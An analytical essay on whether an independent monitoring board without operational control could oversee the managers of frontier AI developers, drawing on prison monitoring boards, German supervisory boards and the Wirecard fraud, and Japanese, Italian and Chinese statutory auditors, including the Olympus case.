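# Independent monitoring boards at AI developers: can a body without operational control check managers?

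## What a monitoring board is and which powers it lacks

A monitoring board is a standing body, separate from a company's management, that inspects the conduct of the company's directors and managers and reports what it finds. It lacks operational control, meaning that it cannot make or direct business decisions. At a developer of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems), those are decisions about what to train, release and fund, and whom to hire. The question is whether a board without this control can still find out if the people who run the company are behaving as they should.

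Such bodies exist outside business. Every prison in England and Wales has an Independent Monitoring Board, made up of members of the public appointed by ministers. Under the Prison Act 1952, in the section on *Visiting committees and boards of visitors*, any member may enter the prison at any time and has free access to every part of it and to every prisoner. The members are unpaid, as the Independent Monitoring Boards' *Written evidence (PRI0027)* (2025) to a parliamentary committee explains, and they report what they find to those running the prison. They also hear complaints, but the governor runs the prison.

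### Who does what in a company

Shareholders own a company in the sense that they have a claim on whatever remains after it has paid everyone else, but they decide very little. According to *Separation of Ownership and Control* (Fama and Jensen, 1983), shareholders of a large corporation generally vote on board membership, the choice of auditor, mergers and new issues of stock, and delegate the rest to a board of directors. The board delegates most of that work to executives under a chief executive, but keeps the right to ratify major policies and to hire, fire and pay the top executives.

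The most widely used statement of what a board should do is the *Recommendation of the Council on Principles of Corporate Governance*, which the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, issued in 2015 and revised in 2023. Under it, boards should guide strategy, review annual budgets, oversee large capital expenditures and risk management, and select the chief executive. Boards do some of this work through committees of a few directors each. An audit committee oversees accounts and internal controls, and others may deal with pay, nominations or risk. Committees monitor and advise, but the full board remains responsible for decisions unless the law provides otherwise.

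Company boards take two main forms. A single-tier board both directs the company and oversees its executives, some of whom may sit on it. A two-tier board has a management board of executives, which runs the company, and a separate supervisory board, which oversees it and may not include managers. The *Corporate Governance Factbook 2025* (OECD, 2025) compares the rules for listed companies in 52 jurisdictions. Single-tier boards are the norm in 24 of them, including the United States, and two-tier boards in 7. Another 18 let companies choose. The remaining three, Italy, Japan and Portugal, offer several options and provide for an additional statutory body, mainly for audit.

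An audit committee differs from a monitoring board because its members also sit on the full board, where they vote on strategy and budgets, so they later inspect the results of decisions they helped make. A supervisory board is less involved in daily business, but in most two-tier systems it appoints the managers, a power that goes well beyond monitoring.

### The agency problem

Anyone who relies on an agent to act for them faces the agency problem, in which the agent knows more than they do and may want something different. Marks (1999), in *The Separation of Ownership and Control*, describes the corporate version. Shareholders of a public company have little or no direct control over managers' decisions. The usual explanation is a collective action problem, since a small shareholder who spent a month investigating the managers would do all the work and receive only a small fraction of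 the benefit. Marks traces the resulting costs to adverse selection (shareholders cannot see a manager's real qualities when choosing one) and moral hazard (once in the job, the manager can act in ways shareholders cannot see).

Fama and Jensen explain why the people at the top of a complex organisation cannot learn everything by asking. Specific information, their term for detailed knowledge that is hard to pass from one person to another, is scattered among people at every level. This is surely true of an AI developer. The engineer who ran a safety test knows which results looked odd and which shortcuts the team took to meet the deadline, and little of this fits into a paper for the board. The OECD notes that even ordinary directors from outside management do not typically have the same access to information as key managers.

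Fama and Jensen then split every decision into four steps:

- initiation: somebody proposes a use of resources, say a large training run
- ratification: somebody chooses which proposals go ahead
- implementation: somebody carries them out
- monitoring: somebody measures how the decision makers performed and hands out the rewards

They call the first and third steps "decision management" and the second and fourth "decision control". They hypothesise that where the people who make important decisions do not bear a major share of the financial consequences, the organisations that survive are those that separate decision management from decision control. They argue that this holds for large corporations, big professional partnerships, mutual funds and nonprofits.

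A monitoring board does not fit this scheme neatly. It monitors decisions but leaves ratifying them to somebody else, and it does only half of the monitoring, since it measures performance but sets nobody's reward. Fama and Jensen claim that the boards at the top of such organisations "always" have the power to hire, fire and pay the senior managers and to ratify important decisions. That claim is about which forms had survived by 1983, and it does not show that a body with less power must fail. It does suggest that a board that can only measure is a poor substitute for an ordinary board of directors and is more promising alongside one.

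The agency problem in this literature is about investors' money, but a dangerous AI system may harm people who own no shares. Even if managers and shareholders agreed perfectly, the public could still have reason to want somebody watching both. Company law partly addresses this. Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial arm are public benefit corporations, US companies whose directors must balance profit with a stated public purpose. But the directors have wide discretion in weighing these interests, which is a reason to monitor them as well as the executives.

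### What counts as conduct

A monitoring board at an AI developer would first have to check whether managers follow the company's published safety framework, which commits the company to testing its models for dangerous capabilities and applying safeguards. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards, and the chief executive or his designee decides whether the model is safe enough to release (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). A monitor could check whether the group finished its assessment before the release, whether the chief executive had the recommendation when he decided, and whether he recorded a reason if he departed from it. It could do this without judging whether the model should have been released.

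The monitor would also check whether managers tell the board of directors the truth, by comparing what they told the directors with what they knew at the time. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, it gave as its reason that he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. The monitor would also check what managers do about incidents they know of, such as a security breach or a model that acts outside the limits of a test. A manager who does nothing leaves fewer traces than one who does something wrong, so the monitor most needs to establish who knew of the incident and when they learned of it.

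A monitoring board checks managers' conduct, not their business judgement. The OECD recommends protecting directors from lawsuits over decisions they made in good faith and with due diligence, even when the decisions turn out badly, and a monitoring board needs a similar line between bad judgement and misconduct. A manager who skips a test and tells the board that the model passed it has misbehaved, but one who follows every step of the framework and then releases a model that causes harm has exercised judgement, perhaps very badly.

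If a company's framework is vague enough, almost any release complies with it, and a board that monitors conduct will have nothing to report, however worrying the release. The board can hold managers to the company's commitments, but somebody else has to make sure those commitments are worth keeping.

### From seeing documents to deciding

An overseer's possible powers can stand in a rough order, from the least hold over a company's decisions to the most.

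1. See documents. HM Inspectorate of Prisons, in its *Submission to the Ministry of Justice's consultation*, counts among the minimum powers of an inspector the power to require people to hand over relevant information, including documents and recordings.
2. Question staff. The inspectorate also wants private interviews with anyone who may be able to help an inspection. Prison monitors have something close to this, since the Independent Monitoring Boards' *Our eyes on the inside, a voice on the outside* tells prospective volunteers that they can talk to prisoners out of sight and hearing of staff.
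3. Report privately, to the managers themselves or to whoever stands above them. The prison boards report both to those running the prison and to the Secretary of State.
4. Publish. The prison boards also issue a national annual report, which anyone can read.
5. Withhold approval. Shareholders hold this power over mergers: the directors can negotiate whatever they like, but the deal fails if the vote goes against it.
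6. Appoint and remove. A board of directors has this power over the chief executive, and shareholders have it over the directors.
7. Decide. The overseer itself chooses what the company will train, release, fund or staff.

The first four powers are monitoring powers. They let an overseer obtain information and share it, but leave every decision to someone else. The seventh power is operational control. The fifth and sixth fall between monitoring and control, and they cause most of the confusion about what kind of body a company has set up.

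An approval right lets its holder block a decision but not make a different one. The holder can keep a model from release, for example, but cannot order the company to build a safer one. Managers will stop making proposals they expect to be refused, however, so an approval right in regular use begins to influence what the company does. Fama and Jensen's terms reflect this, since ratification is part of what they call control. The power to appoint and replace managers gives its holder no say in any single decision, but managers know who can replace them and can be expected to bear that in mind whenever they decide something.

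The two best-known oversight bodies at AI companies hold some of these intermediate powers, which a pure monitor lacks. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can require changes to safety procedures and halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own safety thresholds. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can appoint and remove four of the company's seven directors.

These powers are ranked by how much control they give over decisions, not by how effective they are. A published report can hurt a company more than a refusal of consent that nobody outside hears about. A body with a higher power may also lack the lower ones. For example, the outside directors on a single-tier board may be able to dismiss the chief executive but still depend on the chief executive's staff for almost everything they read.

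### Ignored, or told more?

Two intuitions about monitoring boards conflict. One is that managers will ignore the reports of a body that cannot act, because they have no reason to fear it and plenty of other things to do.

The prison boards provide some evidence for this. In their *IMB 2025 National Annual Report* (2026), the Independent Monitoring Boards judged that progress on significant concerns they had raised over the years about immigration detention was "in many regards, negligible". In the Prison Reform Trust's *PRT comment* (2026) on the report, Pia Sinha, the campaigning charity's chief executive, complained that ministers and the prison service had "too often" noted the boards' warnings and ignored them.

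These accounts come from the monitors and a sympathetic charity, and they do not show how a stronger body would have fared. The boards also described crumbling buildings and relentless population pressure, and a board with a veto over the governor's decisions could not have built new cells either. More importantly, the boards did find the problems, but the response to their findings failed. Their experience is fairly encouraging about whether a monitor can establish what managers are doing, but discouraging about whether managers will then change their behaviour.

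The other intuition is that a monitoring board can benefit from its lack of power, because a body that takes no decisions has none of its own to defend. Suppose the directors approved a model's budget and launch date, and a year later somebody asks whether the safety testing was rushed. An honest answer may reflect badly on the directors. The OECD has a related worry about two-tier boards, where a retiring head of the management board sometimes becomes chair of the supervisory board and may then oversee the results of his own decisions. A monitoring board whose members come from outside the company avoids this. On this view, managers may also tell it more, because admitting a mistake to a body that cannot fire anyone is less risky than admitting it to the board of directors.

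The first half of this argument seems right, but the second half is much less secure. A monitor that can publish, or that reports to the directors, can still do a manager serious harm, and managers will presumably realize this. People may also talk to a board because it has power. Fama and Jensen expect a corporate board to learn about top managers partly from one another and partly from their subordinates. The board uses what it learns to set rewards and rank the managers, which gives an ambitious executive a reason to speak up about a colleague. They also expect that top managers can effectively be fired only with the board's consent, which protects those who inform the board from reprisals by other executives. An employee deciding whether to talk to a monitoring board will know that it cannot offer promotions or stop a dismissal.

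## Two-tier boards: supervisors who appoint the managers

A German supervisory board has to oversee a company's managers without managing the company itself. It appoints those managers and can block some of their transactions, so it has considerably more power than a monitoring board. If supervisors who can dismiss a chief executive still fail to find out what he is doing, more power over managers is probably not what a monitoring board needs most.

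### What the Stock Corporation Act provides

A German stock corporation (Aktiengesellschaft, or AG) has both a supervisory board and a management board. Under the Stock Corporation Act, the management board runs the company "on its own responsibility", according to the English translation on the publisher juris's federal law portal.

Shareholders elect the supervisory board at their general meeting. The by-laws may also let particular shareholders appoint members directly to up to a third of the shareholders' seats. At companies covered by Germany's co-determination laws, employees' representatives hold some of the seats. Where employees and shareholders have equal numbers, the board has 12, 16 or 20 members depending on the size of the workforce, according to the Frankfurt School's *Corporate Governance in Germany*. Other boards can have as few as three members. Terms last about five years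 at most, and early removal of a member elected by shareholders requires three quarters of the votes cast. Managers have no say in who supervises them, except through any shares they own.

An employee who sits on an AI developer's supervisory board may know things that aren't in the board's papers, such as how a team actually ran a safety test. But she also works for the managers she supervises.

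Managers may not be supervisors. A supervisor may stand in for a missing manager for up to a year, but may not act as a supervisor during that time. At listed companies, former managers must wait two years before joining the supervisory board, unless shareholders with more than 25 per cent of the votes nominate them. Because of this exception, the waiting period only partly addresses the OECD's worry about retired chief executives.

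The supervisory board appoints each manager for up to five years at a time, sets the managers' pay and represents the company in lawsuits against them. It can dismiss a manager early only for "grave cause", such as a gross dereliction of duties, an inability to manage the company properly, or a vote of no confidence by the shareholders. The dismissal stands unless a final court ruling overturns it. Supervisors who merely dislike a manager's strategy therefore have to persuade the shareholders to vote no confidence or wait for the manager's term to end.

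The managers must report to the supervisory board on fixed subjects:

- the business policy they intend to follow, including plans for finance, investment and staff, at least once a year
- profitability, at the meeting that deals with the annual accounts
- sales and the general state of the business, at least once a quarter
- transactions that could significantly affect profitability or liquidity, if possible early enough for the supervisory board to give its view first

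The supervisory board can require further reports from the managers at any time. A single member can also require one, but the managers then send it to the whole board.

The Act lets supervisors check these reports by inspecting the company's books, records and assets, including cash. They can send one of their own members to do this or hire an expert. They also instruct the outside accounting firm that audits the annual accounts. The Act gives them much less help with talking to staff, because they ordinarily get information by asking the management board for a report.

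The supervisory board may not take over any part of management, but either it or the by-laws must name types of transaction that need its consent. The Act leaves most of this list open, but requires consent for loans to managers and, at listed companies, for deals with related parties (such as a business that a manager controls) worth more than 1.5 per cent of the company's assets. An AI developer with this structure could presumably add new model releases or training runs above a certain cost to the list. If the supervisory board refuses consent, the managers can appeal to the shareholders, who can override the refusal with three quarters of the votes cast.

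The German supervisory board has appointment power and approval rights but no operational control. It also lacks the prison monitors' power to publish, and its members must not disclose confidential reports or their own deliberations. To raise an alarm, they can call a general meeting, and they must call one when the company's interests require it. They have a personal reason to look carefully, because they owe the company compensation if they neglect their duties, and in a dispute they must prove that they took due care.

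### Supervisors who meet four times a year

The main objection to supervisory boards is that their members are part-timers who learn only what managers choose to tell them. The Act requires a listed company's supervisory board to meet only twice in each half of the year, and it lets one person sit on as many as ten supervisory boards, with each position as chair counting as two. Between meetings, most of what a supervisor knows about the company comes from documents that the managers' staff wrote. Managers may also have reason to tell a board less when it can dismiss them, a problem with its own theory, which is discussed later.

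Defenders can reply that the reports are a legal duty, so a manager who leaves an important transaction out of a quarterly report breaks the law. The four meetings are a minimum, and any member can demand another, which must take place within two weeks. The supervisory board also instructs the auditors, so it can ask them what they had trouble confirming and need not rely only on the managers for information.

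Supervisors can ask questions, but they need to know which ones to ask. If the auditors got their evidence from the managers, they may only repeat what the managers said. Wirecard was a severe test of both points.

### Wirecard

Wirecard AG was a payment company based near Munich. It joined the DAX, then the index of Germany's 30 leading shares, in 2018 and filed for insolvency on 25 June 2020. A week earlier its auditor, EY, had announced that €1.9 billion, roughly a quarter of the balance sheet, was missing from the accounts (Jakubeit, 2021, *The Wirecard scandal and the role of Bafin*).

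Much of the trouble lay in what Wirecard called third party acquiring, in which outside partner companies handled payments for merchants and owed Wirecard a commission. Trustees supposedly held some of the money in escrow accounts on Wirecard's behalf. The *Financial Times* began to report accounting irregularities at Wirecard's Singapore subsidiaries on 30 January 2019. That April it reported that in 2016 three obscure partners had brought in just over half of the group's revenue and 95 per cent of its profit before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation. Much of this business ran through subsidiaries in Dubai and Ireland. According to the newspaper, neither EY nor its network had audited those subsidiaries' accounts.

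By then the supervisory board had good reason to use its powers. Any one member could have demanded a report on the three partners. The board could have asked for the contracts and sent an expert to confirm the escrow balances with the banks, although the banks and trustees would have had to cooperate. The cash turned out to be missing, and checking cash is about the most basic thing a supervisory board can do.

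Wirecard's supervisory board had some excuses for not acting at once. Law firms looked into the Singapore allegations, and EY carried out extra audit work on them. Germany's financial regulator also temporarily banned bets against Wirecard's shares, which lent credence to the company's claim that others were manipulating its stock (Insurance Journal, 2021).

The supervisory board commissioned a special audit on 31 October 2019, nine months after the first Singapore article, and chose KPMG, another large accounting firm, to do it. According to KPMG's *Report Concerning the Independent Special Investigation* (2020), the board asked it to follow the payments that ran through one of the partners, examine how Wirecard booked the revenue, look into its cash advances to merchants, and go over the earlier work on Singapore. The board later added a purchase in India for which Wirecard had allegedly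 overpaid. KPMG reported only to the supervisory board and did not tell EY how the investigation was going.

This was a reasonable way to set up an independent inquiry, but the investigators depended on the company for documents. Some arrived months late and others never came. Wirecard repeatedly postponed interviews with key staff. It told KPMG that nobody took minutes at management board meetings and supplied a list of the board's resolutions instead. KPMG then received a resolution that was not on the list, so it could not tell whether the list was complete. Nearly all the documents were electronic copies, which KPMG had no way to authenticate.

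KPMG also asked for any reports that came in through Wirecard's internal whistleblowing system. At the end of the investigation, it received confirmation that there had been none. Yet whistleblowers had talked to the *Financial Times*, and outsiders sent KPMG information directly, some of them anonymously.

On 27 April 2020, after six months of work, KPMG reported that it could neither confirm nor rule out that the partner revenues for 2016 to 2018 existed. It blamed poor internal organisation and, above all, the partners' unwillingness to cooperate. Matthias Hauer, a member of parliament, said in his Bundestag speech *Rede zum Fall Wirecard am 02.07.2020* that page 16 of the report showed about €1 billion missing from escrow accounts.

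This is easier to judge in hindsight, because some of the evidence in April 2020 was reassuring. KPMG had received more than 200 million data records for December 2019, and its unfinished analysis had found no material discrepancy with the accounts. It also had copies of two bank confirmations addressed to EY, which named Wirecard companies as the beneficiaries of the funds. KPMG had wanted confirmations directly from neutral offices at the banks, but the pandemic delayed this, and KPMG declined to vouch for the copies it had.

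Still, the supervisory board did not have to wait for proof of fraud. During the investigation, KPMG had written to it about the considerable delay in handing over documents. When managers keep an investigator waiting for months, the delay is itself evidence about them, and a board could argue that it alone is a gross dereliction of duties. If a board treats missing evidence as neutral, dishonest managers have a good reason to withhold or destroy it.

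The former chief executive, Markus Braun, told the German parliament's committee of inquiry on 19 November 2020 that he had seen no failings by the supervisory board or the auditors, and that somebody had apparently deceived the auditors on a massive scale (Deutscher Bundestag, *Stenografisches Protokoll der 6. Sitzung*, 2020). He was in custody at the time and refused to answer questions, so his statement is weak evidence. But his claim raises a problem for any monitor, because one who relies on the same documents as the auditors will be deceived by the same forgeries.

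Parliament's investigators were harder on EY. BNN Bloomberg's *EY's Wirecard Audits Faulted by German Parliament Investigator* reports that the firm signed off the 2016 accounts although its audit had raised about 20 issues. It accepted late answers from Wirecard's board without obtaining documents to prove them. The Irish Times' *EY audit failings on Wirecard laid bare in ‘dynamite’ report* adds that EY failed to scrutinise the Asian operations central to the fraud. EY says it was the victim of an elaborate fraud.

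This evidence both weakens and supports the argument from direct contact with auditors. The auditors had taken the managers' word on important matters, so their approval of the accounts was weaker evidence for the supervisors than it seemed. But EY knew that it had raised about 20 issues. A supervisor might have learned a great deal in an afternoon by asking EY in private which of them rested on documents and which on the managers' answers.

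### What the reform changed

In October 2020 the FDP (2020), a liberal party then in opposition, put a motion to parliament calling for reforms. The party described Wirecard's corporate governance as weak and pointed to the company's many declared departures from the German Corporate Governance Code, a set of recommendations for listed companies. Wirecard also had no audit committee until early 2019. Parliament passed a reform law, the Financial Market Integrity Strengthening Act, in 2021.

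The Stock Corporation Act, as it stood in February 2023, addresses several of the complaints. Managers of listed companies must set up suitable systems of internal control and risk management. Public-interest companies, including listed ones, must have an audit committee. At least one of their supervisors must be an expert in accounting and another in auditing. When the supervisory board calls in the auditor as an expert, the managers stay out of the meeting unless the supervisors consider their presence necessary.

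The most important change for monitoring is that members of the audit committee can now bypass the management board. Through the committee's chair, they can get information directly from the heads of departments that handle the committee's business, such as accounting, risk management and internal control. But the management board must be told without delay whenever this happens, so a department head who answers awkward questions knows the managers will hear about it. The right also covers only department heads, who may be involved in the misconduct themselves. A monitoring board at an AI developer would want to get information from the people who ran the tests without telling their bosses.

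### Do two-tier boards monitor better?

Wirecard is one company, and companies with single-tier boards have had frauds too. Researchers need to compare many firms to find out whether a separate supervisory board generally does better.

French companies have been free to choose between single and two-tier boards since 1966, which makes France a useful place to compare them. In *Freedom of choice between unitary and two-tier boards*, Belot, Ginglinger and colleagues (2014) found that firms where managers have more opportunity to extract private benefits tend to have two-tier boards. Firms with severe asymmetric information, where insiders know far more than outsiders, tend to have a single board. The departure of chief executives depends more strongly on company performance in firms with two-tier boards, and the researchers interpret this as a sign of closer monitoring.

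This is the best evidence here in favour of separate supervisors, but the firms chose their own boards, so the two groups differed in other ways too. The study found that companies that are hard to judge from outside tend to avoid two-tier boards. The companies that have them therefore tend to be easier to judge, and any board would find it easier to dismiss a bad chief executive at such a company. The stronger link between performance and dismissal may come partly from the type of company and not from its supervisors. An earlier version of the study, *Lessons from The French Exception*, also found that firms that markets and institutions already watch closely are less likely to have a two-tier board.

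More data on these choices does not remove the problem. Gelter and Siems (2026), in *Unpacking Board Model Choice in Europe*, study 147,000 firms in fourteen countries and note how little research there is on why companies choose one model over the other. Their earlier account of the project, *Elective Corporate Governance* (Oxford Law Blogs, 2024), calls the rules "menu laws" because lawmakers offer two ready-made templates and let each firm pick. Such data can show which firms choose which model. To learn what effect the board itself has, a researcher would need something that pushed firms from one structure to the other for reasons unrelated to their management, such as a new law that applied to only some of them.

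Comparing countries that impose different boards avoids the problem of firms choosing their own. In *The Effectiveness of Corporate Governance in One-Tier and Two-Tier Board Systems*, Jungmann (2006) analysed the financial performance and board turnover of the largest companies listed in Frankfurt and London, over a total of 400 financial years. German stock corporations must have a supervisory board, so the German companies did not choose to have one. But Germany and Britain also differ in who owns shares, how takeovers work and whether employees sit on boards, and any of these could affect how often managers lose their jobs. With only two countries, a researcher cannot separate the effect of the board from that of everything else that differs between them.

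These studies measure whether managers leave when financial results are poor. That is a sensible test for shareholders, but a weak test of whether a board can verify conduct. Wirecard reported large profits for years, and a supervisory board that judged its chief executive strictly by reported performance would have kept him. Similarly, an AI developer could skip its safety tests and still have strong financial results.

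Frontier AI developers look much more like the French firms that chose a single board, since their managers know far more than outsiders about the technology and its risks. If they could choose freely, they would probably choose a single board too, but that would not show that a single board monitors them better. The French firms presumably chose whatever suited their owners or managers, and nobody involved had to represent the people outside the company whom it might harm.

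## Statutory monitors without a vote in Japan, Italy and China

Wirecard's supervisory board could appoint and dismiss the managers but learned too little about what they were doing. Company law in Japan, Italy and China has long provided for monitors with far less power. They inspect the directors' conduct and attend board meetings, but they cannot vote or choose the managers. They are the closest business equivalent to a monitoring board, and they have a poor reputation. Lawmakers in Japan and China have responded by letting companies replace them with directors who can vote, on the assumption that the lack of a vote was a large part of the problem.

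### Japan: the right to question anyone

The Japanese monitor is the statutory auditor (*kansayaku*), who is a person rather than an accounting firm. Large companies also hire an accounting firm to audit their accounts. The rules are in the Companies Act, which the government publishes in English on its Japanese Law Translation site.

Shareholders elect Japanese statutory auditors for about four years, twice the usual term of a director. A company with a board of auditors needs at least three, at least half of them from outside, and at least one must work full time. An auditor may not also be a director or employee of the company. A finance manager can therefore become an auditor immediately after retiring, but would not count as an outsider.

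The Act protects auditors from managers in several ways. Directors nominate candidates, but need the consent of the sitting auditors. Shareholders can remove an auditor early only with two thirds of the votes at a shareholders' meeting, and an auditor removed without good reason can claim damages. Shareholders set the auditors' total pay, which the auditors can divide among themselves. The company must also cover the auditors' expenses unless it can prove they were unnecessary.

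A statutory auditor can at any time demand a report from any director, manager or other employee, and can investigate the company's operations and finances. German supervisors ordinarily have to go through the management board for this. The auditors may agree on a joint work plan, but it cannot stop any of them from investigating alone. At an AI developer, an auditor with these rights could demand a report directly from the engineer who ran a safety test.

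Auditors must attend board meetings and give their opinion when they think it necessary. They are not members of the board, as the law firm Monolith Law Office explains, so they have no vote. If they find misconduct, they must report it to the board without delay. If the directors do nothing, the auditors can still:

- call a board meeting themselves, if the directors fail to call one promptly
- warn the shareholders, if a proposal that the directors are about to put to them is illegal or grossly improper
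- seek a court order to stop a director who is breaking the law or the company's articles, where this is likely to do the company substantial harm
- represent the company in a lawsuit against a director
- dismiss the accounting firm for neglect or misconduct, if they all agree

The court order is the most powerful of these. A shareholder who wants the same order must show that the damage would be irreparable, so an auditor can act earlier. But the order does not cover decisions that are reckless but lawful. An AI developer's safety framework is usually a company policy, and a court might not treat a breach of it as a breach of the law. A company that wanted its monitors to be able to seek an order over such a breach could write its main safety commitments into its articles.

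### Olympus

Olympus, a Japanese maker of cameras and medical equipment, hid investment losses of more than $1.5 billion for over 20 years. According to *The Olympus Scandal and Corporate Governance Reform* (Aronson, 2012), the company had speculated to protect its profits against a strong yen, and lost heavily when Japan's bubble burst in the early 1990s. A new accounting standard in 2000 would have exposed the losses by requiring companies to value such investments at market prices. Olympus removed the losses from its accounts by selling the bad assets at their original cost to entities that it controlled and had financed.

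Another rule change required Olympus to include those entities in its own accounts from 2007. It then paid far too much for three Japanese companies and for Gyrus, a British maker of medical equipment, and used the excess to cover the losses. Olympus paid about $2 billion for Gyrus, plus a $687 million fee to a small American financial firm. KPMG's Japanese affiliate, which audited the accounts, objected to how Olympus had booked the three Japanese purchases. Olympus replaced it with EY's affiliate.

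Michael Woodford, a long-serving British employee, became president in April 2011. That summer a small magazine, *Facta*, began writing about the acquisitions, and Woodford asked questions about them. The board dismissed him in October, and he went public.

The statutory auditors had not stopped any of this. In January 2012 a panel of lawyers appointed by Olympus found that five current and former auditors had breached their duties. It held them responsible for 8.4 billion yen in damages, about $109 million at the time (Claims Journal, 2012). Nearly half of this fell on Minoru Ota, who had headed the accounting division in the 1990s. According to the Jamaica Observer's *Olympus probe finds five auditors responsible* (2012), the panel said he knew of the cover-up and failed to draw attention to it. It held the other four, two of them outsiders, responsible for overlooking the directors' illegal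 acts.

DW's *Olympus lawsuits* (2012) reports that Olympus also sued Hideo Yamada, another former auditor, along with the former president. Yamada was one of 19 current and former executives who, the company said, had taken part in the fraud or known about it. The auditors filed that lawsuit on the company's behalf, according to an earlier report in Claims Journal (2012). So they did use their power to sue, but only after Woodford had exposed the fraud. Nine days after the lawsuit was filed, the panel published its findings against the five auditors, three of whom were still in office.

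The statutory auditors had some excuse. The same panel cleared both accounting firms, which had far more staff, because it thought the managers had hidden the fraud too well for the firms to unravel, but Japan's financial regulator later ordered both firms to improve. Even without knowing about the hidden losses, a statutory auditor could have asked why an adviser's fee came to a third of the purchase price. He could also have asked KPMG's affiliate what it had objected to and why it was leaving. Shozo Yamazaki, then head of the Japanese accountants' institute, noted that the investigations into Olympus and another company had raised concerns about how outside and statutory auditors worked together (Yamazaki (2011)).

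### Italy: monitors chosen by the owner

Italy has required companies to have a board of statutory auditors (*collegio sindacale*) since 1882, although small firms are now exempt. The board typically has three members, mostly accountants and lawyers from outside the company (Bianchi Fedrigoni, *The Italian Collegio Sindacale*, 2026). Shareholders elect them and fix their pay in advance. The three auditors at Amplifon, a listed hearing-aid retailer, took office in April 2024 and will serve until shareholders approve the 2026 accounts, according to the company's page *Board of Statutory Auditors*. Under the Italian Civil Code, shareholders can remove an auditor early only for just cause, and a court must approve the removal.

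The auditors check that directors obey the law and the company's articles, manage the company properly and maintain adequate internal controls. They attend board meetings, inspect documents and can ask directors and employees for explanations at any time. Many also used to audit the accounts, but a reform in 2003 gave much of that work to outside firms. The auditors can take serious irregularities to a court and, at a listed company, must report irregularities to Consob, the market regulator. Because this reporting is mandatory, it is harder for managers to talk them out of it. The auditors are also personally liable for damage that results from poor oversight, and Italian courts do not accept passivity as a defence when misconduct was visible.

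On paper, this is a strong monitor. Its main weakness is that many Italian companies have one dominant owner. An owner with 60 per cent of the votes can choose the directors and, under ordinary majority voting, would choose their monitors too. *On the Role of the Board of Statutory Auditors* (Melis, 2004) examines the statutory auditors of listed companies in this setting, after reforms in the late 1990s that included the "Draghi reform" of the rules for such companies.

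Italian law reserves at least one auditor's seat at listed companies for a candidate of the minority shareholders, and since a reform in 2005 that auditor has chaired the board of auditors. Small investors are the people a dominant owner is most likely to cheat, so their candidate has a good reason to look closely. The other auditors can outvote the chair, but each auditor may carry out inspections alone. This suggests reserving a seat on an AI developer's monitoring board for someone chosen by people the company's decisions could harm. Those people would be much harder to assemble than shareholders, who are listed in a register and have a vote.

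Parmalat, a family-controlled Italian food group, collapsed in 2003 after a huge accounting fraud. Melis (2005) found that nothing in its structure made the insiders accountable, and he counted the role of the statutory auditors among the typically Italian features of the case. Jones and Melis (2021) argue in *The Continuity of the Board of Statutory Auditors* that, over its history, the institution gave companies legitimacy but did little substantive monitoring. If they are right, a weak monitor can be worse than none, because outsiders become less vigilant when they see that a monitor is in place.

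Bianchi Fedrigoni is less pessimistic. He reports that some boards are proactive and influential while others are largely ceremonial. He also reviews a large 2011 study of private firms by Cameran and Prencipe, in which the quality of reported earnings did not differ significantly between firms audited by a board of statutory auditors, an individual auditor or an accounting firm outside the largest few. This is weak evidence about how well the boards monitor directors. A board could do well on earnings quality and still miss a chief executive who lies to his colleagues, and the study had no group of firms without an auditor.

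According to his book, members of the board may also advise the company on tax and legal matters, which is more worrying. Companies whose auditors have better professional connections pay lower effective tax rates, apparently because the auditors carry expertise from one client to the next. Managers will welcome this help, but providing it gives an auditor a reason to stay on good terms with them.

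### China: from honoured guest to watchdog

Unlike a German supervisory board, a Chinese one does not appoint the managers. Under the Company Law, shareholders elect some of its members and employees elect at least a third. Members serve three-year terms, and directors and senior managers may not join. The supervisors can inspect the company's finances, attend board meetings and question the directors. They can also call a shareholders' meeting, propose a director's dismissal to the shareholders and, if shareholders ask, sue a director who has harmed the company.

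As in Germany, the employee members know the company from the inside but work for the people they supervise. In *Empirical insights into supervisory boards of listed companies in China*, Smith and Tian conclude from first-hand evidence and legal cases that these boards have limited power in practice because their members have conflicting roles. Smith and Tian favour transferring more power to independent directors.

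Xiao, Dahya and Lin (2004), in *A Grounded Theory Exposition of the Role of the Supervisory Board*, interviewed people about supervisory boards at listed companies and sorted the boards into four types:

- honoured guest
- friendly advisor
- censored watchdog
- independent watchdog

An honoured guest board has a seat and is treated courteously, while a friendly advisor makes suggestions. A censored watchdog looks for misconduct but cannot freely say what it finds. Most of the boards described in interviews from this period belonged to the first three types.

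None of these boards had a vote on the board of directors, so the lack of a vote cannot explain why some became independent watchdogs and others became guests. Xiao and his co-authors attribute the difference to several factors, including the characteristics of the supervisory board and the power relations around it. Their interviews predate a 2005 revision of the law that strengthened the supervisors' powers, so the mix of types may be different today. Interviews are also a poor way to measure how common each type is across a whole economy, but they are good evidence that all four exist.

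The supervisors also shared the job of overseeing managers with independent directors, who by 2003 had to make up at least a third of the directors at every listed company. Each group could assume that the other had checked. In a 2006 survey by the CFA Institute, a professional body for investors, respondents felt that this overlap had made the supervisory board's role increasingly unclear, according to Deloitte.

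### Replacing the monitors with voters

Japan began by adding outside directors, who can vote, alongside the statutory auditors. The Tokyo Stock Exchange used to accept either an independent director or an independent statutory auditor, and most listed companies chose an auditor, according to the law firm Nishimura & Asahi. The exchange then asked them to try to elect at least one independent director. A later change in the law required large public companies that have statutory auditors and file securities reports to have an outside director.

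Since 2015, Japanese companies have also been able to replace their statutory auditors with an audit and supervisory committee. Its members are directors, so they vote on the company's business and on who leads it. The committee must have at least three members, most of them outside directors, and none may be an executive or employee. It must consent to the nomination of its own members, and it can give the shareholders' meeting its opinion on the other directors' appointment and pay.

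At companies that switch, committee members serve for two years instead of four, and none has to work full time. The committee decides which of its members will investigate, whereas any statutory auditor can start an investigation alone. Committee members are also directors, and a director who has no objection recorded in the minutes is presumed to have agreed with the board's decision. They therefore share responsibility for decisions they may later have to examine, which is the problem with audit committees in general.

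Companies may choose a committee for reasons unrelated to better monitoring. A large listed company with statutory auditors must have at least two outside auditors and one outside director. With a committee, it needs only two outside directors and can offer those seats to its existing outside auditors. A comparison of companies that switched with those that did not would therefore have the same weakness as the French research on two-tier boards, because the companies chose their own board structure.

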